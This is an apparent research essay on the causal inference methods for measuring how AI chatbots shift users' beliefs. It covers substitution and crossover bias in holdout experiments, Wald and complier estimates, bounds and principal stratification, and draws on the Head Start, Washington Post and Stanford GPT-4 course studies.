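|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.50 | 800 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.66 | 1,390 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.82 | 2,960 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 1.26 | 6,180 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 20,020 | 25 |

Planning is hard because the real share is unknown, and the sample needed at 80% is more than four times the sample needed at 30%. A provider that assumes nobody will switch could easily run a holdout that is too small. Asking about beliefs beforehand would reduce all these samples by the same proportion, so the multiples in the last column would not change.

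A 3.5-point effect on a scale with that spread is 0.14 standard deviations, which is a generous assumption. The quiet persuasion in the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had an effect of only 0.034 standard deviations. If a holdout without substitution would find an effect that small, the substitution in the running example would raise the number of people needed in each group from about 13,600 to about 50,000. If 3% of people answer the survey, the provider would have to invite about 1.7 million people per group. Only a few companies have enough users to do this, and they would have to withhold the chatbot from all 1.7 million people in one group.

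### Job training, preschools and the term "substitution bias"

In an earlier study of US job training, the economist Heckman and his colleagues named this problem *substitution bias* and described it alongside *dropout bias*. Both occur in the running example. The 42 users who switch to B when they lose A are like the people who were excluded from the training program and trained elsewhere, and the 10 who have A but prefer B are like those who were admitted but left for something better.

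Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for poor children, provides a case with detailed figures. In 2002 a lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants would be offered a place. An offer raised test scores by about 0.17 standard deviations in the first year, and the gain faded over the next two. Scholars and policymakers mostly took this as evidence that the programme did not work.

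Kline and Walters found that the offer moved 45.5% of applicants into Head Start from care at home and 23.2% from other preschools, many of them publicly funded. Another 13.6% attended Head Start even without an offer, which in a chatbot holdout would be crossover. The offer did not change where these children went, so they add nothing to the ITT, like people whose use of AI does not change. The remaining children stayed out of Head Start even when offered a place.

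So about a third of the children whom the offer brought into Head Start would have gone to another preschool anyway. The lottery alone cannot separate the programme's effect on them from its effect on the others, so Kline and Walters used a statistical model of how families choose. They found large gains for children who would otherwise have stayed at home and small gains for those who would have attended another preschool. If the small gains were zero, the whole effect of the offer would come from the 45.5% whom the offer drew from home, and their scores would have risen by about 0.37 standard deviations, more than twice the ITT.

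Earlier studies of Head Start without random assignment had found larger and longer-lasting benefits. Most of them estimated the program's effect relative to home care, and Kline and Walters suggest that this may explain part of the disagreement. Research on AI could produce a similar conflict. A laboratory study that compares a chatbot with no AI may find a substantial effect on beliefs, while a holdout of the same chatbot may find almost none, and both results could be correct.

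The Head Start experiment also shows that an ITT can decline over time even when the treatment remains about as effective. Among children who entered the lottery at age three, the effect of the offer fell from 0.19 standard deviations in the first year to 0.09 in the second. By then, many families without an offer had reapplied and got in. Kline and Walters estimate that the effect on children who entered the programme because of the offer, calculated by dividing the ITT by the first stage, fell only from 0.28 to 0.25. Substitution could have a similar result in a chatbot holdout. If 30% of the running example's chatbot users had found a replacement by an early survey and 80% by a later one, the ITT would drop from 2.66 to 1.26 points, which could be mistaken for a decline in the chatbot's influence.

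Kline and Walters treat substitution as part of the setting in which a government decides whether to expand a programme, not as a flaw in an experiment. Expanding Head Start would also draw some children from other preschools, so the right measure of the benefit is the effect compared with families' next-best choice, provided the other preschools have room and the expansion attracts a similar mix of families. Kline and Walters add that experiments which artificially prevent substitution may misjudge the effects of a real policy.

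This contradicts Heckman and colleagues less than it seems to. With random assignment, the difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the effect of assignment. It becomes biased when read as an estimate of something else, such as the effect of training compared with no training. A provider can use the 1.82 points without adjustment to estimate how users' beliefs would change if it closed its chatbot to a few more of them, but not to estimate how much AI is shaping those users' beliefs.

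### AI answers at The Washington Post

The Washington Post ran what amounts to a holdout of an AI feature in autumn 2024, before launching it publicly. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the newspaper's records of 37,561 readers who searched its website between 1 October and 7 November. The Post assigned each browser to a group at its first search. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary list of articles. The other 10,922 saw an AI-written answer, citing up to five Post articles, above the same kind of list. Any control reader could have put the same question to ChatGPT or another assistant, and the newspaper's records would not have shown it.

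Readers with the AI answers searched 29% more often and consumed 82% more information, or 2.48 items per reader instead of 1.36. This measure counts an AI answer on the screen and an article the reader opened as one item each, and the answers account for 1.04 of the 1.12 additional items. The answers were short, so the increase was only 14% when Lee and colleagues counted words. Readers with AI answers also spread their attention over more topics, while the share who encountered at least one of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

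The Post did not disclose the code that assigned readers to groups, and readers' characteristics before their first search predicted their group slightly better than expected by chance. The differences between the groups were small, and adjusting for them changed the estimated increase only from 1.12 items to 1.13.

These results are intention-to-treat effects, and the decomposition applies to them. State A means searching the Post with AI answers, state B means getting AI help only from somewhere else, and state N means doing without AI. How much substitution distorts the results depends on the difference between Y(B) and Y(N), which varies with the outcome being measured.

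For items consumed on the Post's own site, the difference is probably small, because a conversation with ChatGPT doesn't add to the count. But ChatGPT could indirectly lead a control reader to open fewer Post articles than one who used no AI, because the reader already had an answer. That would make the measured benefit of the Post's feature larger than its benefit compared with no AI. ChatGPT might instead send the reader back to the Post through a link, which would make the measured benefit smaller.

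When the outcome is information from all sources, AI answers that readers see elsewhere count toward it. If control readers saw an average of 0.5 more AI answers elsewhere because they went without the Post's, the difference between the groups would be about 0.62 items instead of 1.12.

There is little evidence of how often control readers used other AI instead. Substitution was probably rarer than it would be among people who lose a chatbot they use every day, because control readers had never had the feature. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the visit. If many control readers had left the Post to ask an assistant, that share might have been higher for them. But the similar rates do not rule out substitution, because a reader can consult ChatGPT in another tab and come back, and some readers in the other group may have left because the AI answer told them all they wanted to know.

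Readers could also cross over between groups, because the Post's software recognised browsers, not people, and someone who searched on a laptop and then on a phone could end up in both. About 29% of the browsers in the data received AI answers, so a control reader who searched on a second device had roughly a 29% chance of seeing them there. This matters little for a count of what happens in each browser, but it would matter for a survey of beliefs, because a person has the same beliefs on both devices.

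The Post's experiment did not measure beliefs. If it had, substitution could have affected the result far more than it affected the count of articles and answers. At least 81% of the readers assigned to AI answers saw one. If no control readers had used AI, the average difference in beliefs between the two groups would have been about 81% of the answers' average effect on the readers who saw them. If 60% of the readers who saw an answer would otherwise have asked an equally influential assistant, and the effect was the same for everyone, the difference would have been about 32% of that effect.

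## Complier average effects and the choice of what counts as treatment

The ITT of 1.82 points in the running example is an average over all eligible users, including the 30 in every 100 who never open the chatbot. To estimate the effect on people who do use it, the provider can divide the ITT by the first stage, which is the difference between the two groups in the share who use the treatment:

CACE = ITT ÷ first stage

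This ratio is the *Wald estimator*. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, trace it to a method of fitting straight lines that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1940. For example, if 10% of people use a treatment only because of their assignment, and it moves each of them by 20 points, the average over everyone moves by 2 points. Dividing 2 by 0.10 recovers the 20-point effect on the people who used the treatment because of their assignment.

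Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, works through an example with 2,861 patients, in which researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. The letter raised the share of patients who got the vaccine by 11.9 percentage points and lowered the share who went to hospital with flu-related illness by 1.5 points. Dividing the second change by the first gives a reduction in hospitalizations of about 12.5 points among patients whose vaccination depended on the letter. The division also raises the standard error from 1.1 points to 9, so the true effect could easily be zero.

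The arithmetic is just as easy in a chatbot experiment, but the provider first has to decide what counts as using the treatment. In the running example, the estimate is 2.6 points if the provider counts only the use of chatbot A, and 6.5 points if it counts the use of any AI. A's real effect compared with no AI is 5 points.

### The assumptions as claims about chatbot users

Imbens and Angrist proved in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (1994) that the ratio equals the average effect among compliers under certain conditions. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin restated those conditions in terms of potential outcomes in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996). If the conditions fail, the ratio is just one intention-to-treat effect divided by another.

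In the proof, people fall into four groups according to how assignment would affect their use of the treatment. Besides compliers, there are *always-takers*, who use it under either assignment, *never-takers*, who use it under neither, and *defiers*, who use it only if the provider withholds the chatbot.

Random assignment requires that whether a user keeps the chatbot is unrelated to what the user already believes or how they would react to losing it. A properly random draw ensures this, but a provider could violate it by quietly restoring access to customers who complain and then leaving them out of the analysis. As in the decomposition of the ITT, users must also not affect one another. This assumption can fail if a withheld user has his wife enter his questions into her account.

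The exclusion restriction is the claim that losing the chatbot changes a person's beliefs only by changing their use of the treatment. Imbens calls this the most critical of the assumptions and typically the most controversial. Random assignment does not guarantee it, as Imbens and Angrist point out, and the data cannot confirm it. Nobody can judge whether it is plausible until the provider has defined the treatment.

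Monotonicity means there are no defiers. If the treatment is use of the withheld chatbot, monotonicity almost certainly holds, because a defier would have to ignore the chatbot while it was available and get around the block once it was not. If the treatment is use of any AI, a defier is someone who would not use AI while ChatGPT was available but would resent losing it and sign up for Claude. The ITT subtracts the effects of AI on defiers. Suppose AI raises the support of 20 compliers by 3 points each and of 10 defiers by 6 points each. These effects cancel, so the ITT is zero even though AI raised support in both groups. Imbens notes that a few defiers do little harm if compliers greatly outnumber them.

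Finally, the first stage must not be zero, which means that withholding the chatbot has to change how many people use the treatment. The provider can check this condition if it can measure use. A first stage only slightly above zero is also a problem, because dividing by a small number turns small errors in the ITT into large errors in the estimate.

### Who counts as a complier

In the running example, the definition of treatment decides whether the 42 users who switch from A to B are compliers.

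| Users per 100 | With A on offer | Without A | If the treatment is "used A" | If the treatment is "used any AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | A | No AI | Complier | Complier |
| 42 | A | B | Complier | Always-taker |
| 10 | B | B | Never-taker | Always-taker |
| 20 | No AI | No AI | Never-taker | Never-taker |

If the treatment is "used A", the first stage is 0.70, because 70% of the offered group and nobody in the withheld group use A. The estimate is then 1.82 ÷ 0.70 = 2.6 points, which is the correct average for the 70 compliers. A adds 5 points compared with no AI for 28 of them and 1 point compared with B for the other 42, and (28 × 5 + 42 × 1) ÷ 70 = 2.6. The exclusion restriction holds because the remaining 30 people do the same thing under either assignment.

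So 2.6 is the effect of A compared with a mixture of 40% no AI and 60% B. That mixture depends as much on the wider chatbot market as on the chatbot under study. The estimate for the same chatbot would be 3.8 if the substitution share were 30%, and 1.8 if it were 80%. A provider that repeated its holdout a year later and got a smaller estimate therefore could not conclude that its chatbot had become less persuasive.

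Even the meaning of "used A" can change during a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies the definition and versioning of treatment as a gap in existing standards, which mostly assume that an intervention stays fixed. If the provider updates the model in week four of an eight-week holdout, the 2.6 is some blend of the effects of two models.

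Some researchers doubt that the effect on compliers is worth knowing. Imbens quotes the economist Angus Deaton as saying, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, complained that most researchers do not say whether they care about compliers or study them only because the mathematics allows it. Imbens answers that noncompliance leaves no better option. He compares it to a drug trial that enrolled only men, where the researcher should report the result for men and admit that it may not hold for women.

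Part of the complaint is that nobody can tell which individuals are compliers. This is less of a problem in a holdout without crossover if the treatment is "used A", because the compliers are then the people who use the chatbot when they have it, and the provider can find them in the offered group's logs. If the treatment is "used any AI", the compliers are the 28 who would give up AI if they lost A. While they still have A, the provider can't use the logs to tell them apart from the 42 who would switch to another AI.

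### Why "any AI" gives 6.5

Broadening the definition of treatment to include using either A or B does not give a provider the effect of AI compared with no AI in this example. With A on offer, 80 of every 100 users use A or B. Without it, 52 use B. The first stage is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28, and the estimate is 1.82 ÷ 0.28 = 6.5 points, which is not the gain for any user in the example.

The error comes from the 42 switchers. They count as AI users under both assignments, so they add nothing to the first stage. But having A instead of B still raises each switcher's outcome by one point, which adds 0.42 to the ITT. This violates the exclusion restriction, because assignment changes their beliefs without changing their treatment. The Wald estimator divides the whole ITT by the compliers' share, 0.28, so the switchers add 0.42 ÷ 0.28 = 1.5 points to the true effect of 5.

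Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators*, give the general formula for treatments that come in ordered levels and that researchers recode as yes or no. Studies of imprisonment often do this. If whatever sends some defendants to prison also lengthens the sentences of others who were going anyway, the estimated effect of "any prison" absorbs the effect of the longer sentences. In the chatbot example the formula becomes:

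estimate = 5 + (effect of A − effect of B) × 42 ÷ 28

Rose and Shem-Tov warn that such an estimate can fall outside the range of possible effects. If 99% of A's users switched to B, there would be 99 switchers for every stopper, and the estimate would be 5 + 99 = 104 points, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 100.

The next table varies the effect of B, with the substitution share at 60% and A's effect at 5 points throughout.

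| Effect of B against no AI | Estimate for "used A" | Estimate for "used any AI" |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| +5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| +4 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 7.4 | 18.5 |

"Used any AI" gives the right answer when A and B have equal effects. Switching between them then leaves beliefs unchanged, so the exclusion restriction holds and 1.40 ÷ 0.28 = 5. The answer is still right if the effects are equal only on average among the switchers. If B has no effect, "used A" gives 5 instead, because using B is then equivalent to using no AI. The provider cannot tell from the holdout alone which row of the table applies.

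Even if A and B have equal effects, the "any AI" estimate describes only the people who stop using AI. If A and B both changed the 42 switchers' outcomes by 7 points, and A changed the 28 stoppers' outcomes by 2, the estimate would be 2, but the average effect on A's users would be 5.

Rose and Shem-Tov also point out that the recoding is harmless if assignment only moves people from no treatment to some, never from some to more. They think this very likely held in the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which a lottery gave low-income people access to Medicaid, because applicants had to have been uninsured for at least six months. In a holdout, the condition would mean that nobody substitutes. A researcher can check whether the offer reduces the number of people at any level of treatment above none, which it cannot do if the condition holds. In the running example, the offer cuts the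 number who use only B from 52 to 10. A researcher would see this drop in a survey of which assistants people used, but not in a survey of only whether they used AI.

A broader definition of AI use can make this worse. Suppose 20 of the 28 stoppers still read AI summaries in search results, that those summaries alone raise support by 1 point, and that the provider counts them as AI use. Only 8 people per 100 now move from no AI to some AI, so the first stage falls to 0.08. The ITT falls only slightly, to 1.62, so the estimate rises to about 20 points. If all 28 read the summaries, the first stage is zero and the estimate is undefined.

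### Minutes and messages

The amount of use also varies. A heavy user who drops to a few minutes a week with a rival assistant has lost most of their AI use, but a yes-or-no measure would not show this. The provider could therefore define the treatment as minutes a day with any assistant, or as messages sent, and divide the ITT by the difference in average use between the groups.

Angrist and Imbens show that the result is a weighted average of the effects of each additional unit of treatment, with weights proportional to the number of people whose use crosses that unit because of the assignment. Suppose A's users spend 30 minutes a day on it, and those who switch spend 24 minutes on B. Withholding A then reduces total daily use by 30 minutes for each of the 28 stoppers and by 6 minutes for each of the 42 switchers, an average of 10.92 minutes per eligible user. Dividing 1.82 points by 10.92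 minutes gives about 0.167 points per minute, or 5 points for 30 minutes. The stoppers contribute to this average over all 30 minutes, and the switchers contribute only over the last six.

That calculation gives the correct 5 because the figures make every minute with either chatbot worth a sixth of a point. With other figures it goes wrong:

| Switchers' minutes a day with B | Average difference in minutes | Estimated effect of 30 minutes |
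|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.8 | 3.25 |
| 24 | 10.92 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

A provider that multiplies a per-minute estimate by 30 to get the effect of half an hour has to assume that the thirtieth minute has the same effect as the first, that a minute affects all users equally, and that a minute with B has the same effect as a minute with A. These assumptions seem doubtful for beliefs, since one conversation about immigration might matter more than a month of recipes. Counting messages instead of minutes has the same problem.

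Angrist and Imbens illustrate the weighting with schooling. US men born early in the year could legally leave school with slightly less education than men born late in the year. In the 1970 census, men born in the first quarter of the years 1920–1929 had 0.18 fewer years of schooling than those born in the fourth quarter and earned about 0.9% less a week, which implies that each year of schooling raised weekly earnings by 5.3%. But most of the weight falls on grades eight to twelve, so the estimate provides little evidence about the effect of university. A holdout in which most people cut their AI use from 30 minutes to 24 would provide equally little evidence about the effect of the first minutes of use.

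Monotonicity also becomes harder to satisfy, because it now requires that nobody spend more time with AI after losing A. Someone who needs 40 minutes with a weaker rival to do what took 30 minutes with A violates it. Angrist and Imbens point out a partial check, which is whether the share of people above each level of use is at least as high in the offered group as in the withheld group.

### Comparing people by what they used

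A *per-protocol* analysis skips the ratio and drops everyone who didn't do what the experiment intended. Here it would compare people who were offered A and used it with people who had A withheld and used no AI. An *as-treated* analysis keeps everyone but regroups them by what they used, so someone who had A withheld and turned to B is counted as an AI user.

Both lose the protection against bias that random assignment provides. Suppose neither chatbot affects beliefs. The 28 stoppers and the 20 people who never use AI support the policy at 40 points, while the 42 switchers and the 10 loyal users of B, who are keener on technology, support it at 60. Each assigned group averages 50.4, so the ITT is correctly zero.

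| Analysis | AI side of the comparison | No-AI side | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assigned | 50.4 | 50.4 | 0 |
| Per-protocol | 52.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| As-treated | 55.8 | 40.0 | 15.8 |

The 12-point difference in the per-protocol analysis comes entirely from comparing different kinds of people, because the analysis excludes switchers only from the withheld group. A larger experiment would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

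Medical researchers know this bias well. *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives an invented example of a useless operation. Of 100 patients assigned to surgery, 15 die while waiting for it and 15 die later. Of 100 patients assigned to ordinary care, 30 die. If the analysis drops the patients who died waiting, the surgery group has 15 deaths among 85 patients, or 18%, compared with 30% in the ordinary care group, and the operation appears to cut the risk of death by 41%.

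Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects*, state that dropping people who deviate from the protocol is safe only if they are a random subset of their assigned group. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, adds that bias is a particular concern when the groups differ in how often people deviate and why. In a holdout, the groups differ about as much as they could in both respects, because following the protocol means carrying on as usual in the offered group but going eight weeks without readily available AI in the withheld group. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that the traits behind people's compliance often go unmeasured, so adjusting for age, education and past use would not reliably remove the bias.

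The Wald estimator also uses data on who used the treatment, but only to calculate the share of users in each assigned group. It does not compare the beliefs of users with those of non-users.

### A programming course that offered GPT-4

*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly offered students one chatbot while another, ChatGPT, was available on the open web throughout. In spring 2023, they randomly assigned 5,831 active students from around the world in Code in Place, Stanford's free online programming course. From week four, 3,581 students had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4 on the course site, and an email told them about it. The other 2,250 had neither. Nine days later, the course invited everyone to take an optional exam.

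Of the students who were sent the offer, 77.6% opened the email, but only 14.2% (510 students) used the chat before the exam. The researchers did not record visits to ChatGPT, but in a separate survey of the course, about 2% of students said they had used it.

The offer reduced exam participation by 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.9), from 48.4% of students in the control group to 44.1% in the offered group. Homework completion in the final week fell by a similar amount. These are intention-to-treat effects, so students' use of ChatGPT does not bias them as estimates of the offer's effect.

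If the treatment is "used the course's GPT-4", dividing by the first stage gives −4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about −30 percentage points. This is the effect of use only if the offer did not affect the students who ignored the chat. Those students took the exam at a rate of 41.1%, so under that assumption their counterparts in the control group would have done the same. The control group's average could then reach 48.4% only if more than 92% of its would-be chat users took the exam, compared with 62.4% of actual users. Before the trial, users had attended an average of 1.75 of two class sections and non-users 1.64, a much smaller difference than one would expect between groups with exam rates of 92% and 41%.

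More plausibly, the advertisement itself put some students off. The introduction to the chat discussed how AI might change programming, and Nie and colleagues suggest that it may have made students worry about their job prospects or reminded them that they distrust AI. Nearly half had said they were taking the course to get a programming job. Such an effect reaches students who never open the chat, so it violates the exclusion restriction under any definition of use.

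Nie and colleagues also suggest that the offer may have led some students to ChatGPT, where they learned what they wanted and lost interest in the course. The offer would then have increased the use of outside AI, whereas in a holdout, withholding AI increases it. If an extra 10% of students had gone to ChatGPT for this reason, the first stage for "used any AI" would be 24.2% and the estimate about −18 points. The survey gives little support for a shift that large. If instead 2% of the control group used ChatGPT, and all of them would have used the course's chat if offered it, the first stage would be 12.2% and the estimate about −35 points. For exam participation in this trial, the choice between "GPT-4 in the course" and "any AI" matters less than the effect of the advertisement.

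The problem is even clearer among the 180 students from countries that score low on the United Nations Human Development Index. The offer raised their exam participation from 27.5% to 42.3%, while 14.4% of those offered the chat used it. Dividing the 14.8-point increase by 0.144 gives an effect of use of about 103 percentage points, which is impossible. The sample is small, and the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it may be due to chance. But anyone who reported only the 14.8 points would not notice the problem with attributing the increase to use of the chat.

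Nie and colleagues calculated an effect of use on exam scores, where they consider the exclusion restriction reasonable, but not on participation. Among students who took the exam, the group offered the chat scored 0.91 points higher out of 100. About 20% of the exam-takers in that group had used the chat, and 0.91 ÷ 0.20 is roughly the 4.5 points they report. When they used a statistical model to fill in scores for students who had skipped the exam, the estimate rose to 6.86 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.30 to 14.13.

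They support the exclusion restriction by noting that students who were offered the chat but ignored it scored only about half a point above the control group. But this comparison by use has the weakness described above, because the control group still includes the students who would have used the chat. The offer also changed who took the exam, so the exam-takers in the two groups are no longer alike by design, and the estimate depends on how well the model predicts the scores of students who did not take it.

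If the 4.5 or 6.86 points are an effect of use at all, they are the effect of using the course's chat for up to nine days instead of whatever the same students would have done without it. In spring 2023, if the survey is right, that was mostly studying without ChatGPT. If the trial were run today, many more of the would-be users in the control group would already be using another assistant, so the same division would mostly measure the benefit of the course's chat over other assistants.

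In the Stanford design, the email about GPT-4 reached thousands of students who never used the chat, and it may have changed their behaviour anyway. A holdout has an advantage here, because a person who never opens a chatbot is unlikely to notice its removal unless the company tells them.

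## Estimating the effect against no AI from a single-provider holdout

A holdout of one chatbot has one random assignment, which gives the provider one equation. In the running example, it is:

1.82 = 0.28 × (effect of A against no AI on stoppers) + 0.42 × (effect of A against B on switchers)

Of every 100 users who lose chatbot A, 28 give up AI ("stoppers") and 42 replace A with B ("switchers"). An effect of 5 points for stoppers and 1 point for switchers satisfies the equation, since 0.28 × 5 + 0.42 × 1 = 1.82, but so do effects of 6.5 and 0, or 2 and 3. A larger sample would make the estimate of 1.82 more precise but wouldn't help the provider choose between these pairs.

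The provider wants to know how A affects all its users compared with no AI, but solving the equation wouldn't be enough. Most of those users are switchers, who use A in one group and B in the other, so nobody observes their beliefs without AI. The provider must either make an assumption about those beliefs or estimate the effect only for stoppers.

### Bounds

The provider can look for the range of effects that fit the data instead of a single value. Let *a* be A's average effect compared with no AI, and *b* be B's. If A's average effect is the same for stoppers and switchers, the equation becomes:

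1.82 = 0.28*a* + 0.42(*a* − *b*) = 0.70*a* − 0.42*b*

so *a* = 2.6 + 0.6*b*.

Assume that B's effect has the same sign as A's and is no larger, so that *b* lies between zero and *a*. If *b* is zero, *a* is 2.6. If *b* equals *a*, then 0.28*a* = 1.82 and *a* is 6.5. These limits are the two Wald estimates from the previous section, and the true value of 5 lies between them.

The lower limit needs only the ITT and the share of the offered group who use A, which the provider has in its logs. The upper limit also depends on how many people stop using AI altogether. If the provider knew only that the substitution share was between 30% and 80%, an ITT of 1.82 would put the upper limit anywhere from 3.7 to 13, while the lower limit would stay at 2.6. Sampling error widens the range further: with 2,960 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ITT runs from about 0.55 to 3.09. Even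 if the provider knew the shares exactly, the range for A's effect would then run from about 0.8 to 11 points.

The upper limit also depends on the assumption of equal effects. Without that assumption, the equation can still be rearranged to give:

average effect of A on all its users = 2.6 + 0.6 × (effect of B on switchers)

The lower limit is still 2.6, because B's effect is still at least zero. But B's effect on switchers can now be as large as A's effect on them, and the data do not limit either. If both chatbots move switchers by 20 points and A moves stoppers by 6.5, the ITT is still 1.82, but A's average effect is 14.6. If everyone would answer 50 without AI, A's average effect is limited only by the end of the scale, to at most 32.6 points.

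A provider that doubts the assumption can replace it with a weaker one about how much more A influences switchers than stoppers.

| Largest effect of A on switchers | Upper limit for A's average effect |
|---|---|
| Half its effect on stoppers | 4.6 |
| Equal to its effect on stoppers | 6.5 |
| Twice its effect on stoppers | 10.4 |
| Three times its effect on stoppers | 14.3 |

For stoppers alone, 6.5 remains a valid upper limit as long as A raises switchers' support at least as much as B does.

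If B shifts support in the opposite direction, both limits can be wrong, and the holdout data would not reveal the error. For example, when B lowers support by 4 points, the ITT is 5.18 and the same calculation gives a range of 7.4 to 18.5, which excludes the true effect of 5.

### Comparing users who switch at different rates

A provider can get a second equation by splitting its users into groups with different substitution shares. People who already use another assistant are an obvious group to separate, since they probably switch more readily. Suppose they make up half of eligible users and the chatbots' effects are the same as before.

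| Before the holdout | Stoppers per 100 | Switchers per 100 | ITT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used another assistant | 14 | 56 | 1.26 |
| Did not use another assistant | 42 | 28 | 2.38 |

Let *x* be the effect of A against no AI and *y* the effect of A against B. Then 1.26 = 0.14*x* + 0.56*y* and 2.38 = 0.42*x* + 0.28*y*. The only solution is *x* = 5 and *y* = 1, so B's effect against no AI is 4 points.

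This assumes that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, but people with two assistants may use AI more and be more open to its influence. If A raises support by 8 points and B by 6 among them, while A raises it by 4 and B by 3 among everyone else, the two ITTs are 2.24 and 1.96. Solving the equations then gives 2.4 for A against no AI, which is below the true effect in either group. It also implies that B lowers support by 1 point, although B raises it in both groups.

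The method also needs more people. With 2,960 people in each assigned group, the estimated effect of 5 points has a standard error of about 2.9 points. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 8,000 people in each group.

Kline and Walters tried this approach on the Head Start lottery. Using the lottery alone, they found that attending Head Start raised first-year test scores by 0.247 standard deviations among children who attended because of the offer, about a third of whom would otherwise have gone to another preschool. To separate the effect against other preschools from the effect against no preschool, they used differences in how groups of children responded to the offer. They grouped children by characteristics such as the mother's education, then by the Head Start centre they had applied to. In all but the last row of the table below, the comparison with other preschools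 is the difference between two of their estimates.

| Source of the extra equations | Head Start against home care | Head Start against another preschool |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of children and centres | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| 183 centres or groups of small centres | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Six groups of similar centres | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Characteristics and the six groups | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Selection model, described below | 0.37 | −0.09 |

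The estimates in the first four rows differ on whether Head Start was better than other preschools. One reason is that children's characteristics were much better at predicting who would take up Head Start than who would otherwise attend another preschool. Another is that the effects varied. With more than two groups there are more equations than unknowns, so researchers can test whether one pair of effects fits all the groups, and for Head Start it did not. Kline and Walters show that the method generally fails to produce interpretable effects when no single pair fits, and cite related work by Hull.

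### Modelling why people switch

Kline and Walters therefore built a *selection model*, which describes how families choose and how their choices relate to their children's scores. Each family picks the option it values most out of Head Start, another preschool and home care. The value it places on each preschool option, relative to home care, depends on its recorded characteristics and on two unrecorded tastes, one for Head Start and one for other preschools. An offer makes only Head Start more attractive. Kline and Walters assume that the tastes follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that average scores in each setting change linearly with each taste.

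The model estimates how tastes relate to scores by comparing children in the same setting across the two lottery groups. Of the children without an offer, 55% stayed at home, compared with 9.5% of those with one. Home care was the same in both groups, so any difference in scores between the children at home in each group comes from which children stayed there. This difference varies among groups of families, which lets researchers estimate the roles of the two tastes separately.

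This requires tastes to relate to scores in the same way in every group. The model allows Head Start to benefit the children of college graduates more or less than other children, but it rules out graduates choosing Head Start because their children would gain from it while other mothers choose it for unrelated reasons. Kline and Walters found similar patterns whether they relied on family characteristics or on centres. A formal test did not reject the assumption, though they note that it could not detect every kind of failure.

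The model's estimate of the effect of Head Start was 0.370 standard deviations (standard error 0.088) for children who would otherwise have stayed at home, and −0.093 (standard error 0.154) for those who would have attended another preschool. Head Start may therefore have been slightly better or worse than the other preschools. The two estimates imply a combined effect of 0.214, reasonably close to the 0.247 estimated from the lottery alone.

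In the model, moving from home care to Head Start also raised scores less for children who were more likely to attend Head Start. Lee and Salanié (2020), in *Treatment Effects with Targeting Instruments*, reanalysed the lottery without assuming particular distributions of tastes. They considered it plausible that people who choose an option regardless of an offer do better in it, on average, than people who choose it only if they get the offer. Under that assumption, the data could not support a gap between the more and less likely attenders as large as the one Kline and Walters found. The upper bound on the benefit of expanding Head Start was also below Kline and Walters's estimate.

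This assumption has no obvious replacement when the outcome is a belief. Parents may choose a preschool because their child will learn more there, but few people choose an assistant for its effect on their support for a carbon tax. The assumption that tastes work the same way in every group is also doubtful. Some politically active people might prefer B because they like its answers about politics, while students might prefer it because it is free.

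A provider would also need to know which AI each person used. The Head Start researchers interviewed parents and care providers about where each child went. But *Identifying the Effects of a Program Offer* (2017) points out that they did not record which other preschools had offered the child a place. Similarly, a provider that asks people only which AI they used can't tell whether someone who used none chose to go without it or had no other account.

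### Principal stratification

*Principal stratification*, which the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, sorts people into groups, or "strata", by what they would do under each assignment. Stoppers and switchers are two such strata. Since assignment does not change a person's stratum, comparing the same stratum across the offered and withheld groups keeps the benefit of randomisation. But the provider sees what each person does under only one assignment.

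The next table shows what a provider could estimate if it knew everyone's AI use. A still raises support by 5 points and B by 4, but people now also differ in how much they would support the policy without AI.

| AI used during the holdout | Offered A: users per 100 | Average support | A withheld: users per 100 | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 57 | 0 | – |
| Only B | 10 | 77 | 52 | 66.5 |
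| None | 20 | 34 | 48 | 37.5 |

The 10 people who use only B when A is available would use B in either group, and they average 77. The 52 users of B in the withheld group average 66.5 and consist of 10 people like them and 42 switchers. The switchers therefore average (52 × 66.5 − 10 × 77) ÷ 42 = 64 with B. The same subtraction gives an average of 40 for stoppers without AI.

Stoppers and switchers are harder to separate in the offered group, because both use A there and the provider sees only their combined average of 57. That average is consistent with 45 for stoppers and 65 for switchers, which gives the true effects of 5 points and 1 point. It is equally consistent with 46.5 and 64, which would give effects of 6.5 and 0.

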